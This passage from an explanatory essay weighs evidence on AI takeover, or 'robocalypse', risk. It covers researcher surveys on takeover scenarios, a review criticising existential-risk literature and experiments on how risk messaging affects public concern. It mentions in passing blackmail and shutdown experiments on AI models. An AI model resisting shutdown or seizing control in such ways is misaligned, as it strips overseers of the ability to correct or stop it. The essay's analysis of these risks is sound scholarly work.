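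None of these surveys included a question about a war between people and robots. The closest is an earlier one in which Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was. On average, the researchers gave a 16% probability to a single superintelligence and 34% to Christiano's two scenarios combined. They gave another 26% to war and misuse, but "war" meant a war between people that AI had made worse. They could have counted a robocalypse under several of the headings, including "other".

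The AI Impacts figure for loss of control sets a rough upper limit on the probability of a robocalypse. A robocalypse that permanently disempowered humanity would be one case of what that question describes, so someone who answered 10% could not consistently give such a robocalypse more than 10%. The extinction figures set no such limit, because machines might win a war without killing everyone. All of these answers are opinions about events that have never happened, and they came before the agent incidents of 2026.

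### Do takeover stories rest on speculation?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the literature on AI and existential risk deserves much less trust than it gets. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for *AI going rogue?*, published in *AI and Ethics*. Many of these papers compared AI with people in misleading ways, and a considerable share treated consciousness or self-awareness as a turning point without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Some gave precise dates or probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none considered the chips, investment, electricity and politics that advanced AI depends on.

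The last complaint is especially serious for the robocalypse, because a story in which robots just turn on their owners leaves out the factories, repair crews and fuel that the robots would need to keep fighting. Bareis and colleagues are also right that a guess given to a decimal place can look like a measurement.

But the review by Bareis and colleagues doesn't show that takeover is impossible or even unlikely. The argument that ordinary goals can lead to conflict doesn't require a conscious machine. They searched for papers in September 2024, before the blackmail and shutdown experiments and almost two years before the Hugging Face attack. They also left out books, blogs and reports from research institutes, where much of the debate takes place. Binder's work on robot factories and RAND's on extinction both examine physical limits in detail. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their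 sample doesn't cover every view, and that critics in particular seem to publish elsewhere.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that these stories distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased policing and the growing power of a few technology companies. Public attention is limited, they argue, so time spent on distant catastrophes leaves less for other problems. They cite critics of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. They also note that AI companies gain publicity by describing their products as dangerously powerful.

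In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

Some remedies also serve both purposes. Independent testing can reveal both bias and deception in models, and rules against secret loyalties would limit the power of the companies that worry Bareis and colleagues. But the experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, not how governments spend money or legislative time. An emergency power to shut down rogue data centres would not help someone imprisoned because of a faulty algorithm, and a parliament may have time to legislate on only one of these problems.
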